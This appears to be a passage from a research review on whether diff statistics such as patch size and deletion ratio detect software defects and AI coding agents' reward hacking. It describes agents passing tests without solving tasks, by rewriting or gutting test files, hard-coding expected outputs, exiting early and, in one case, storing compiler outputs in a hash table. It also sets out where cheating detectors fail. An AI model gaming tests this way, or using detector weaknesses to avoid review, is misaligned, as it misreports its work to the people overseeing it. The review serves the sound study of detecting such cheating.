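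This result reflects the weaknesses of the neural networks as much as the predictive value of line counts. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepJIT's published program did not read the changed code. It replaced the changes in each file with the same fixed placeholder, for up to ten files, so its input was little more than the developer's message and a count of the files. A version that read the actual code did worse. CC2Vec also lost to the lines-added model, even though its training requires the test changes, without their labels, as *JITLine* (2021) points out. Among later, stronger models, *CCRep* (2023), which uses a model already trained on a large amount of code, beat the lines-added model by 5.6 percent on average. Researchers have also used both the 14 metrics and the lines-added model to predict security vulnerabilities, as in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability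 Prediction* (2025).

A predictor with an AUC of 0.725 is useful for deciding what to read first, but it still makes many mistakes. Zeng and colleagues give an example from Gerrit, a code review program. A developer replaced a database request with a variable that was supposed to hold the same list but sometimes held only part of it. Nobody noticed for two years, and the fix restored the old request. The bug and the fix each delete one line and add one line in the same file, so all their diff statistics are identical.

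### Models that go out of date

The relation between metrics and bugs can change as a project develops. McIntosh and Kamei (2017) studied 37,524 changes to Qt and to OpenStack, a collection of programs for running cloud services. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of the study, bug-prediction models did worse as more time passed between the changes they were trained on and the changes they were tested on.

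More training data does not necessarily help, because the additional data is older. When Zeng and colleagues extended the training period further back, the average AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.702 on OpenStack but rose slightly on Qt. Results also differed between periods of the same project. On Eclipse JDT, a set of tools for Java programmers, DeepJIT had an AUC of 0.749 for changes from 2011 to 2014 but 0.670 for later ones.

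Moving a model to another project also usually lowers its accuracy. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the average AUC of the neural networks and of the older models fell by about 4 percent when they were trained on the other five projects. The lines-added model's AUC did not fall, because it ranks changes in the same order whatever data it is trained on. Kamei, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) found that models work best on a new project when researchers carefully select the training data.

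### Holding back risky changes at Meta

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, a just-in-time model that estimates how likely a diff is to cause a serious incident that affects users. Meta used to forbid nearly all changes during sensitive periods such as holiday weekends. It now uses the score to block only the riskiest 5, 10 or 50 percent, depending on the occasion. Engineers whose diffs are blocked can wait, revise them or ask a manager for an exception.

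The labels are much better than SZZ's, because experts at Meta review every serious incident and identify its cause. The original model was a logistic regression with about a dozen predictors, chosen from nearly 100. They include churn relative to file size, the number of files, whether an earlier incident involved the same file, whether the code belongs to a critical service, and how many diffs the author had submitted before. The model was trained on diffs from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested on 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, with 305 incidents.

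| Share of serious incidents caught | Blocking 5% of diffs | Blocking 10% | Blocking 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model, not trained on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| The same language model, trained on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Blocking the 5 percent of diffs that the regression rated riskiest caught 18.7 percent of the incidents, nearly four times as many as blocking the same number at random. But that meant blocking about 9,050 diffs to catch 57 incidents, so only about one blocked diff in 160 would have caused an incident. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only delays a diff over a weekend, but it would be unworkable if each flag led to an accusation or an hour's investigation.

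The language model in the table reads the diff's title, the author's plan for testing it and the changed code. Meta had already trained it on the company's code and past diffs, but at the strictest setting it did worse than the regression until Abreu and colleagues also trained it on diffs that had or had not caused incidents. So reading code helped only after the model had been trained on examples of the particular harm. The regression's result doesn't show how well churn alone predicts incidents, because the regression also used information about earlier incidents, critical services and authors.

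Meta reports that during one major event in 2024, developers submitted more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services. This is the company's own account, and it has no comparison group. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) later ran a controlled experiment, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. They randomly divided 15,794 of the riskiest diffs, as measured by the newer language-model version of the score, into two groups. In one group, the system added a recommended reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to merge the diff without resolving the risk. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

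Reviewers in that group left 6 percent more comments, and authors abandoned 13 percent more diffs. The share of diffs whose final version scored below the risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while the time from publication to merging increased by only 0.45 percent. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that these are indirect signs of better review. They did not measure whether incidents became rarer, and the risk score is a model's estimate. Authors could avoid the additional review by reworking a diff until its score fell, which may not make the code safer.

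### What line counts add at Prime Video

Amazon's Prime Video faces a similar problem during live sports broadcasts. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that needs no information about authors or past bugs, so that it would work on new projects and avoid judging developers by their records. They identified 149 risky commits from engineers' reports on the causes of incidents and combined them with 2,831 safe ones. That is 19 safe commits for each risky one, roughly the proportion they saw in practice.

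The model used 28 features in three groups. Change-level features are diff statistics, such as added and deleted lines, churn and files changed. Code-level features describe the changed files, including their length, how deeply their conditions and loops are nested, and how many functions they define. The third group covers the purpose of the change and style violations. An LLM computed the code-level and change-level features, and its values correlated only moderately (0.73) with those from conventional scripts.

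Kurup and colleagues then removed one group at a time, or kept only one, to see what each contributed. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR ÷ (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except change-level | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| All except code-level | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
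| Change-level only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Code-level only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Purpose and style only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

Line counts and the other change-level features added nothing once the model had the other groups. On their own, they did better than flagging every commit, which would have given a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. Zeng and colleagues found that lines added beat the other metrics, but their comparison had no measurements of code structure, so the two results are compatible. Kurup and colleagues also averaged each count over the files in a commit. A change of 20 lines in each of ten files therefore looks the same as a change of 20 lines in one file, which loses some of the signal in the total.

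The high scores may partly come from the model recognising files with a bad record. The risky commits came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-related changes, and the code-level features describe the files as well as the edits. Cross-validation would not expose this problem, because commits to the same file can appear in both training and test data. A test on later commits would be more convincing, but Kurup and colleagues leave that for future work. The model also reached an F1 of 0.771 on a public collection of Apache projects, but again with cross-validation.

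Precision also depends on the proportion of bad commits. The reported precision and recall imply that the full model wrongly flagged about 0.3 percent of the safe commits. If it kept the same recall and false-positive rate where only 0.17 percent of changes are bad, as in Meta's test data, its precision would fall from 93 to about 29 percent. The precision of the change-level features alone would fall from 54 to less than 4 percent.

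### From accidental bugs to cheating

The smallest extrapolation would be to use models trained on people's bugs to predict agents' accidental ones. Kurup and colleagues say that their features still apply to AI-generated code because the features describe the change, regardless of who wrote it. The features can be computed for agents' code, but the study does not test whether they predict agents' mistakes as well as people's. If agents made few mistakes in long changes but often misunderstood the task in short ones, a model trained on people's work would wrongly rate the long changes as riskier.

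Features that describe the author are harder to apply to coding agents. Kamei and colleagues measure experience by counting a developer's earlier changes. If every copy of a model shares one count, an agent could become the most experienced developer on a project within days, although it may remember nothing of its earlier work there. If the count restarts with each new version, the newest and probably most capable model would count as a beginner. Experience is an unreliable signal even among people. It raised the risk in three of the eleven projects and lowered it in three others, perhaps because experienced developers work on harder code.

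Some other metrics are of little use on the benchmarks where researchers study cheating. Nearly every SWE-bench task is a bug fix, so the purpose metric hardly varies. Removing a project's history to stop agents from looking up the answer also removes the data for the history metrics. On a live project the history is available, but if a typical bug takes 243 days or more to find and fix, the developer may have replaced the model before anyone knows how good its changes were.

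Predicting cheating is a much bigger step, because the labels mean something different. SZZ labels a change as bad if someone later repaired the lines it wrote. A copied fix that works needs no repair, so it counts as clean. A skipped test may stay skipped for years without anyone filing a bug report. Hard-coded results would probably lead to a report if the code went into use, but most benchmark and training runs produce code that nobody uses. None of the 14 metrics records whether a change edits tests, which is the diff statistic most directly connected to test tampering, so decades of defect prediction provide little evidence about it.

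Size probably predicts bugs because each line is another opportunity for a mistake, and that reason doesn't carry over well to deliberate cheating either. If every added line independently had a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a bug, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n lines, which is 1 percent for 10 lines, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Real bugs are not independent, but the tendency is plausible. An agent that decides to cheat doesn't need many lines to do it. One line can skip a test or end the program early, though a table of memorised test cases can run to thousands. Some of the simplest exploits are small changes that touch few files, which the model of Kamei and colleagues tended to miss.

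Size also varies for reasons unrelated to the author's conduct, mainly because some tasks need more code. This variation helps defect prediction, since larger tasks give people more chances to make mistakes. Comparing attempts at the same task, as Jiang and colleagues do, is more informative about whether an agent cheated. An AUC of 0.725 across thousands of unrelated changes does not show that the longer of two patches for one bug is more likely to be bad, let alone that it passes the tests without fixing the bug.

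## Do patch size and deletions reveal a patch that only satisfies its tests?

Years before language models could repair software, researchers built programs to fix bugs automatically, and many of the patches these programs produced passed the tests without repairing anything. Deleted code was the clearest sign of such patches. Whether deletions help identify them in the work of today's agents depends on why the earlier programs deleted code. Patch size is even harder to interpret.

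### Repairs that removed the feature

GenProg, an automatic repair system, made variants of a faulty C program by copying and removing its statements. It ran the test suite on each variant and accepted one that passed. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues reran GenProg's 414 reported patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Only 110 passed all the tests they were supposed to pass. Many of the test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero, the same weakness that the early-exit exploit uses. For the PHP project, the patched copy of PHP also ran the script that tested the patch. Only five of the 414 patches were correct, and they fixed two of the bugs.

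Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 only removed functionality, as did 59 of the 71 passing patches from two similar systems. Typically, only the failing test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the test pass. In libtiff, an image library, the patches deleted a faulty check against integer overflow, which reopened an old security hole through which an attacker could run code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how far deletion alone could get. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for three, compared with two for GenProg. Its three kinds of edit look quite different in a diff. The line counts below are for an invented 12-line block.

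| Kali's edit | Lines added | Lines deleted | Deletion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the block | 0 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Force the condition before the block to be always false | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insert a return statement before the block | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |

All three stop the block from running, but their deletion ratios range from the lowest possible value to the highest. Qi and colleagues identified the deletions by working out what each patch did, which can't be done by counting lines.

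Deletion didn't separate GenProg's right patches from its wrong ones either. The five correct patches in Qi and colleagues' results were also deletions, because removing an `if` statement was the right fix for both of the bugs they fixed. A perfect deletion detector would flag 99 of the 105 wrong patches and all five correct ones, for an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Deletion did distinguish GenProg's patches from those of human developers, who usually changed or added logic. Earlier papers had asked why GenProg's patches were so much simpler than people's. Qi and colleagues answered that the simple patches didn't fix the bugs, and that a real fix needed more code.

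GenProg could also produce only a limited range of patches. When Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. A language model can write any code, so it has many ways to satisfy a weak test besides deleting the feature.

### Rules against suspicious edits

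If most wrong patches make the same few edits, a repair system could simply refuse to make them. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), examined the passing patches of GenProg and of SPR, a system that often works by changing conditions. They wrote seven rules:

- Do not delete a return, an exit call, an error call or an assertion.
- Do not delete an `if` statement, a switch or a loop.
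- Do not delete the only statement in a block.
- Do not delete an assignment to a variable that the next `if` statement uses.
- Do not delete the line that updates a loop's counter.
- Do not insert an early return or jump.
- Do not add a condition that is always true or always false.

These rules would still catch some agents' exploits. Commenting out an assertion in library code, as o4-mini did, violates the first rule, and exiting early violates the sixth.

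GenProg and SPR broke different rules. Among GenProg's wrong patches, 28 percent deleted an `if` statement and none inserted an always-false condition, which disables a branch without deleting it. Among SPR's wrong patches, 11 percent deleted an `if` statement and 39 percent inserted an always-false condition. A detector tuned to GenProg's deletions would have missed many of SPR's wrong patches.

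Enforcing the rules had little effect on how many bugs the systems correctly fixed. GenProg's correct patches fell from three to two, because the right fix for one bug deleted an `if` statement, and SPR's rose from 12 to 13. The number of bugs with a passing but wrong patch fell only from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. The rules mostly replaced one wrong patch with another, although the new one often removed less code or was closer to the fault. On four of the test programs, the rules cut the number of patches SPR offered from 87 to 54. All 33 that disappeared were wrong, but SPR had no correct patches on those programs to lose.

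Tan and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that banned GenProg from deleting anything. Some of GenProg's patches then inserted early returns that skipped many lines. Such a patch has a lower deletion ratio, but the program still loses the functionality of the skipped lines.

### A classifier with 202 features

In *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to find suspicious patterns instead of writing rules by hand. They call a patch "overfitting" if it passes the tests without fixing the bug. Their system, ODS, compares the syntax trees of a Java program before and after a patch and records 202 features. Of these, 150 describe the operators, variables and statements in the changed code and in up to three statements on either side. Another 26 record repair patterns, such as moving code or wrapping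 it in a condition, and the last 26 describe the context of the edit. ODS feeds all the features to a series of decision trees, which together estimate the probability that the patch is wrong.

To build their training data, Ye and colleagues started with 62,824 patches from 11 repair tools. They removed duplicates and patches that failed the developers' tests, which left 15,857. They then used a test generator to write more tests from the developers' own fixes. They used the 8,299 patches that failed any of these new tests as examples of incorrect patches and left out the other 7,558, which might still have been wrong in ways the new tests missed. They used 2,003 fixes written by people as correct examples, for a total of 10,302.

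In the main test, ODS classified patches from projects it had not seen in training. It had a precision of 94.7 percent and a recall of 70.0 percent on 10,024 patches from 26 projects. However, 83 percent of those patches were wrong, so flagging every patch would have given a precision of 83 percent. ODS flagged 327 of the 1,725 correct patches, a false-positive rate of 19 percent. If only one patch in ten were wrong, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 29 percent.

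A bigger problem with these figures is that every correct example came from a person and every wrong one from a tool, so ODS could do well by recognising the tools' style. A second test avoids this because tools wrote all 902 of its patches, 248 of them correct. ODS had 90.4 percent precision and 94.8 percent recall on this test, but flagged 27 percent of the correct patches as wrong. Those results come from cross-validation, in which patches by the same tool can be in both the training and the test data. Ye and colleagues also trained ODS on patches from 18 of the 19 tools and tested it on the remaining one. Average recall fell to 81 percent, and recall for SequenceR was only 32 percent. SequenceR writes its fixes with a neural network, so it is probably the closest of the 19 to a modern coding agent.

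ODS does not count lines, but one of its ten most useful features was whether a patch changes only a single line. Single-line edits were a sign of a correct patch, while removing a whole `if` block was a sign of a wrong one, as the work on GenProg would suggest. Favouring small edits seems to have caused false alarms on long, genuine fixes. In the JavaScript compiler Closure, ODS flagged 57 of 172 human fixes, which Ye and colleagues attributed to the fixes being complex, with more than ten changed lines.

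Wrong patches looked too simple beside the developers' fixes in Qi and colleagues' study, but too coarse in Ye and colleagues' data. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, cites an experiment in which minimising patches did not eliminate overfitting. The same experiment also found overfitting in patches written by novice programmers.

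### Passing but wrong patches on SWE-bench

Agents working on SWE-bench also produce incorrect patches that pass the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wu et al., 2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. Of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's selected tests, 68 failed a broader set of the developers' tests, and PatchDiff found that 260 behaved differently from the reference patch. On average, running all the developers' tests would have missed 83 percent of the patches for which PatchDiff found a difference.

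A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, because a bug report rarely specifies what should happen in every case. People inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain. If those 77 are typical of the 260 differing patches, between 8 and 28 percent of all passing patches were wrong in a way that PatchDiff could expose, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were wrong.

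Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that were deliberately wrong but would pass the tests. It succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Across 134 published sets of results, models scored 14 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on the other 35, after an adjustment for difficulty. Rajan takes this as a sign that weak tests inflate scores. However, all 14 tasks come from two projects, which the models may simply find easier, and comparing more models does not make up for having so few tasks. Rajan also cites more direct evidence from another study, in which stronger tests rejected 20 percent of the agents' patches that had passed the original tests.

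No one appears to have published a comparison of the sizes of the right and wrong patches in these collections, so there is no evidence that size separates them. There isn't much reason to expect it to, since a wrong patch will often be shorter than the reference patch if it handles the reported case but misses a related one, and longer if it also changes something it should have left alone. Anyone comparing them would have to decide how to treat the uncertain cases, which were two thirds of those that people inspected. Even a clear size difference might only reflect honest mistakes, rather than reward hacking or sabotage.

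### SpecBench and the growth of the gap

Size plays a larger part in SpecBench, the source of the 2,900-line hash table. Zhao and colleagues had agents build whole programs instead of repairing existing ones. The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000. Each agent gets a written specification, starter code and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination. For example, the visible tests for a database check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

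The gap Δ = v − h measures reward hacking, where v and h are the shares of visible and held-out tests that the agent's program passes. If it passes every visible test and 35 percent of the held-out ones, Δ is 65 points. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and, in most set-ups, used v to decide which version to keep. The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which let language models edit and run code.

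Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure is an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, while their detailed analysis gives about 27. This figure is for the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest task is 73 times the size of the smallest, which corresponds to an increase of about 50 points. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

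The gap can have causes other than cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code that couldn't work with the others. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately cheating. Larger programs have many more ways for features to interact, which would explain the trend without any increase in cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits a lack of skill. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on one database task but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

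The clearest cheat came from that compiler task. A compiler has to translate any valid C program, but Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. The resulting program looked up each input and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The outer program picked the hash table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

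### Task size and excess size

SpecBench's trend measures size by the length of the reference solution, which is fixed before the agent writes anything. It shows which tasks are risky, but not whether a particular agent wrote too much. The compiler task allows a rough comparison with task size held constant. Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in another project under constant human supervision, guided by a different set of tests.

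| C compiler | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's hash table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Codex's earlier attempt | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Reference solution | about 50,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The shortest program on this task has by far the largest gap, although longer programs tend to have larger gaps across tasks. Four programs with such different histories can't establish a rule, but they show that the trend across tasks need not hold within a single task. A check for unusually large submissions would flag Claude's compiler, which handles most valid programs, and miss the hash table.

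The size of a submission, S, is the product of task size, T, and excess size, E (S = T × E). Task size is the amount of code that a sound solution needs. Excess size is the submission's size divided by that amount, so a value below 1 means that the submission is shorter than a sound solution needs to be. With the reference solution's size as T, E is 0.06 for the hash table.

Suppose ten agents attempt a small task and ten attempt a large one, with these invented results:

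| Task | Honest runs | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 runs of 10 lines | 1 run of 5 lines |
| Large | 2 runs of 1,000 lines | 8 runs of 400 lines |

Pooling all 20 runs gives 9 × 11 = 99 pairs of one cheating and one honest run. The cheating patch is longer in 72 of them, all of which pair a cheat on the large task with an honest run on the small one. Patch size therefore has an AUC of 0.73, close to the AUC of lines added for ordinary bugs. Within each task, however, every cheating patch is shorter than every honest one, so the AUC is 0. Someone who relied on the pooled figure and chose the shorter of two patches for the same task would pick the cheat every time.

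T is hard to estimate in practice. A benchmark has a reference patch, but good solutions can differ from it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' patches, and some changed different places. During training, an agent usually attempts each task many times, so the median length of its attempts could serve instead, but only if most attempts are honest. In the large task above, the median is 400 lines, the length of a cheat, so the two honest runs look bloated. A reviewer on a live project usually has one diff and no reference patch, and has to guess from the bug report how much code the fix should need.

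### When deletion and bulk are informative

Deletion is most suspicious when a patch removes a check, branch or feature without the task requiring it, especially if few tests cover the removed code. Detecting this takes a parser and some understanding of the request. The deletion ratio is a poor substitute because it doesn't distinguish dropping a feature from legitimate clean-up, and it misses early returns that disable code without deleting it. The ratio would be more useful for an agent known to rely on deletion, as GenProg did, but it would also have flagged GenProg's few correct patches.

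Patch size can be informative when there are several attempts at the same task, but whether a small or large patch is suspicious depends on the exploit. An agent that replaces a hard computation with a few stored answers writes less than an honest one, while an agent that fixes most of the problem and then adds special cases for the remaining tests may write more. The deletion ratio also varies with the exploit, since deleting tests raises it and hard-coding lowers it.

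A single cut-off for "too large" or "too many deletions" therefore ranks some cheats as safer than honest work. A flag could instead measure distance from the expected size in either direction, for instance with |log E|, which gives a patch half the expected length the same score as one twice as long. That would cover both kinds of cheat, but it would also flag honest solutions that are unusually short.

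## How well do diff features identify reward hacking in labelled agent runs?

The most direct test of a diff feature is whether it distinguishes runs labelled as cheating from those labelled as honest. No published study appears to test churn, deletion ratio or patch size this way. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses lines added and deleted to explain which tasks agents solve, not whether they cheat. The evidence from labelled runs instead concerns edits to test files, parsed features of the code, and rules that combine a diff with the agent's commands.

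### 173,561 labelled runs

Jiang and colleagues built by far the largest collection by running Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on programming contest problems. The model had up to three turns per problem. In each turn it wrote complete files, a program ran the visible tests, and the model saw the result before any further turn. Responses were limited to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the programs were short. In one version of the task, the model could rewrite the test file. In the other, that file was read-only, so the model could cheat only in the solution, for example by printing the expected outputs.

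GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the runs. It read the problem, the original and final tests, the submitted files, the visible and hidden test results, and a summary of changes to the test file's syntax tree. A run counted as a shortcut if the files contained test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special cases for visible inputs or a way around the evaluation, even if the attempt failed. A simple rule labelled the other 36,661 runs honest because the agent had left editable tests unchanged and failed them. Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on 375 problems and tested them on 40,552 runs from 315 other problems.

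### Comparing runs on the same problem

For a yes-or-no flag, a short formula gives the same AUC as counting pairs. With the recall of 80 percent and the false-positive rate of 20 percent from the earlier example:

AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.80

Jiang and colleagues calculate a separate AUC for each of the 239 test problems that have both cheating and non-cheating runs, then take the plain average. A problem with one cheating run therefore counts as much as a problem with 40. The other 76 problems, 72 of which had no cheating, are left out, so a detector's false alarms on them don't affect the average.

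| Detector | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test-edit flag | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 15 syntax-tree features | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 features of the solution file | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| All 22 features | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Word frequencies in both files | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-8B as an LLM judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Length of the last response | 0.216 | 0.577 |

The test-edit flag identifies reward hacking well when the model can edit tests, with an AUC of 0.920. Its recall therefore exceeds its false-positive rate by 84 percentage points on average across problems. Since 98.2 percent of the shortcuts in this setting changed the test file, the flag must also have been set for very roughly 14 percent of honest runs. With read-only tests, the flag is never set, so all runs tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

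The 15 syntax-tree features avoid most of those false alarms because they distinguish a reformatted test file from one with weakened cases. Like the flag, they are useless when the tests are read-only, because they all describe changes to the tests.

The other seven features come from the solution file. They measure how many of the visible tests' inputs and expected outputs appear in the code as literals (values written out in full), whether the program reads its input, how often it prints fixed text or compares something with a fixed value, how many branches it has, and how long it is. On their own they catch hard-coding but are poor at finding test tampering. The 22 features work in both settings because each group detects cheats that the other misses. With editable tests, the gain from 0.988 to 0.991 is too small to mean much.

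Searching for literals suits contest problems, where a legitimate solution rarely contains the answers. In a larger code base, more matches will be coincidental. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, also compares the literals in a diff with those in the tests, but it requires someone to judge each match, because common values such as 0 or an empty string are usually harmless.

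An LLM judge isn't necessarily better than these features. Qwen3-8B detected hard-coding very well but missed much of the test tampering, even though it had the original tests and the final files. The hard-coding was unusually easy to spot. In the read-only setting, 93 percent of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut, which helps any detector that reads the words in the code.

### One cut-off for every problem

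A reviewer or an automatic filter needs one cut-off that works on every problem, which is harder to achieve than ranking runs on the same problem. Jiang and colleagues set a cut-off on half of the test problems and applied it to the other half. The 22 features detected 44.0 percent of the shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 74.6 percent at 1 percent and 93.6 percent at 5 percent.

These figures are lower than an average AUC of 0.985 might suggest, because a score that is high for one problem may be ordinary for another. Mixing the two settings may also make detection harder, since the features found 93.4 percent of shortcuts at the 1 percent rate when tested only on runs with editable tests. Jiang and colleagues' main detector combines the 22 features with readings of the model's internal states as it writes code, and found 99.3 percent at the same rate. But the features alone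 took only 1.2 milliseconds per run and required no access to the model.

The agent cheated in about a fifth of the test runs, which makes high precision easier to achieve. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the read-only task after removing the statement that hard-coding was acceptable from the prompt, and the agent took a shortcut in only 37 of 4,000 runs. If the 22 features kept the same recall and false-positive rate there, they would flag about 28 of the 37, along with 40 honest runs, for a precision of 41 percent. Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors based on internal states on these runs but did not report results for the static features.

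### The closest thing to a test of size

The closest measure to patch size in these studies is the length of the last response. With editable tests, its AUC was 0.216, so cheating responses were usually shorter than honest ones on the same problem. Flagging short responses instead of long ones would raise the AUC to 0.784. With read-only tests, cheating responses were slightly longer, so flagging short ones would do worse than chance.

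This fits the earlier finding that the suspicious direction depends on the exploit, but response length is an imperfect measure of patch size. A response contains whole files and any explanation around them, so a model that changes one line may still write out a hundred. Many of the short responses emptied or gutted the test file and supplied no solution, which a reviewer could easily notice without a statistic. This happened in roughly a third of the shortcuts with editable tests. Length is also one of the 22 features, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how much it contributes.

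### Attempted and successful cheating

Flagging only the runs that edited the tests and then passed them has an AUC of 0.502 for finding shortcuts in the editable setting, which is no better than guessing. This is because only 333 of the 2,478 shortcuts succeeded, and those came from just 20 of the 155 problems where the model cheated. On nearly all the other problems, the rule flagged no cheating runs, so almost every pair was a tie.

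For finding successful exploits, the same rule has an AUC of 0.934, while the plain test-edit flag falls to 0.719. The rule also beats a model trained on successes with the 22 features, which reaches 0.833. The comparison is shaky because 80 percent of the successes came from three problems, but it shows how much a detector's score depends on what it is used to detect.

Training a detector on the wrong target can do more harm than choosing the wrong rule. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 22-feature detector only on successful exploits, its AUC for attempts on editable tests fell from 0.991 to 0.246, meaning it ranked most cheating runs below honest ones. Failed attempts were labelled as good behavior in the training data, and many of them edited the tests. Of the successful exploits, 97.6 percent came from the read-only setting, where the tests never change. The detector therefore learned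 to treat an edited test as a sign of honesty. Detectors based on internal states still showed the reversal when trained only on runs with editable tests, so the mix of settings can't be the whole explanation.

Which runs a detector should flag depends on its purpose. Someone correcting a benchmark score needs to find the runs that passed without solving the problem. A developer training an agent also wants to discourage failed hacking attempts, since the next one may work. *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting reward hacking before training starts, also distinguishes attempts from successes and treats harmful tests submitted with a correct solution as a separate case.

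Reviewers mostly see work that passes its tests. Among passing runs with editable tests, the test-edit flag has an AUC of 0.884, the 15 features 0.892 and all 22 features 0.969. Only 17 problems had both honest and cheating runs of this kind, so the differences between these AUCs are uncertain.

### Why these scores may be too high

The labels aren't independent of the features. When GPT-5.4 labelled the runs, it was given a summary of the test file that sorted each change into one of seven kinds, such as "formatting only" or "cases weakened", and seven of the 15 syntax-tree features record the same kinds. Part of the 0.988 may therefore reflect how often GPT-5.4's labels agreed with the summary.

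The labels also depended partly on the flag, because a run that failed the visible tests without editing them counted as honest unless the tests were read-only. Jiang and colleagues checked 901 of these runs and found 5 shortcuts. At that rate, the test runs would include about 42 more shortcuts, all without test edits. Counting them would lower the flag's recall only slightly, from 98.2 to about 96.6 percent.

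As a better check, a human annotator labelled 305 runs without seeing GPT-5.4's labels, though with a language model's help in reading the code. The annotator agreed with the final labels 97 percent of the time. Five of the nine disagreements were over test edits that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts. These are too few to overturn the result, but any bias in the labels probably favors detectors that watch for test edits.

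Information about the labelling process can easily leak into a detector. Jiang and colleagues rejected one feature that recorded whether a run had evidence from the syntax comparison, which only runs sent to the judge, GPT-5.4, could have. With this feature included, the syntax-tree features scored 0.883 on read-only tests, even though those tests could not change, because the detector had learned which runs the judge had examined.

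The prompts also encouraged cheating, but with editable tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" made little difference. The model took a shortcut in 19.5 percent of runs without the phrase and 16.3 percent with it. Permission to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than the encouragement. With read-only tests, whether the model took a shortcut depended almost entirely on the prompt, as the 37 cases in 4,000 runs show.

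A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave similar results when it could edit tests. The flag had an AUC of 0.942, and the 22 features had an AUC of 0.995. Again, 99 percent of the shortcuts were test edits, but many were rewrites of the test file that broke off at the 600-token limit, and some of these may have been mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. Neither model is much like a current coding agent, which can work for hours in a large project and has many ways to cheat besides rewriting the only test file.

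### When agents rarely edit tests

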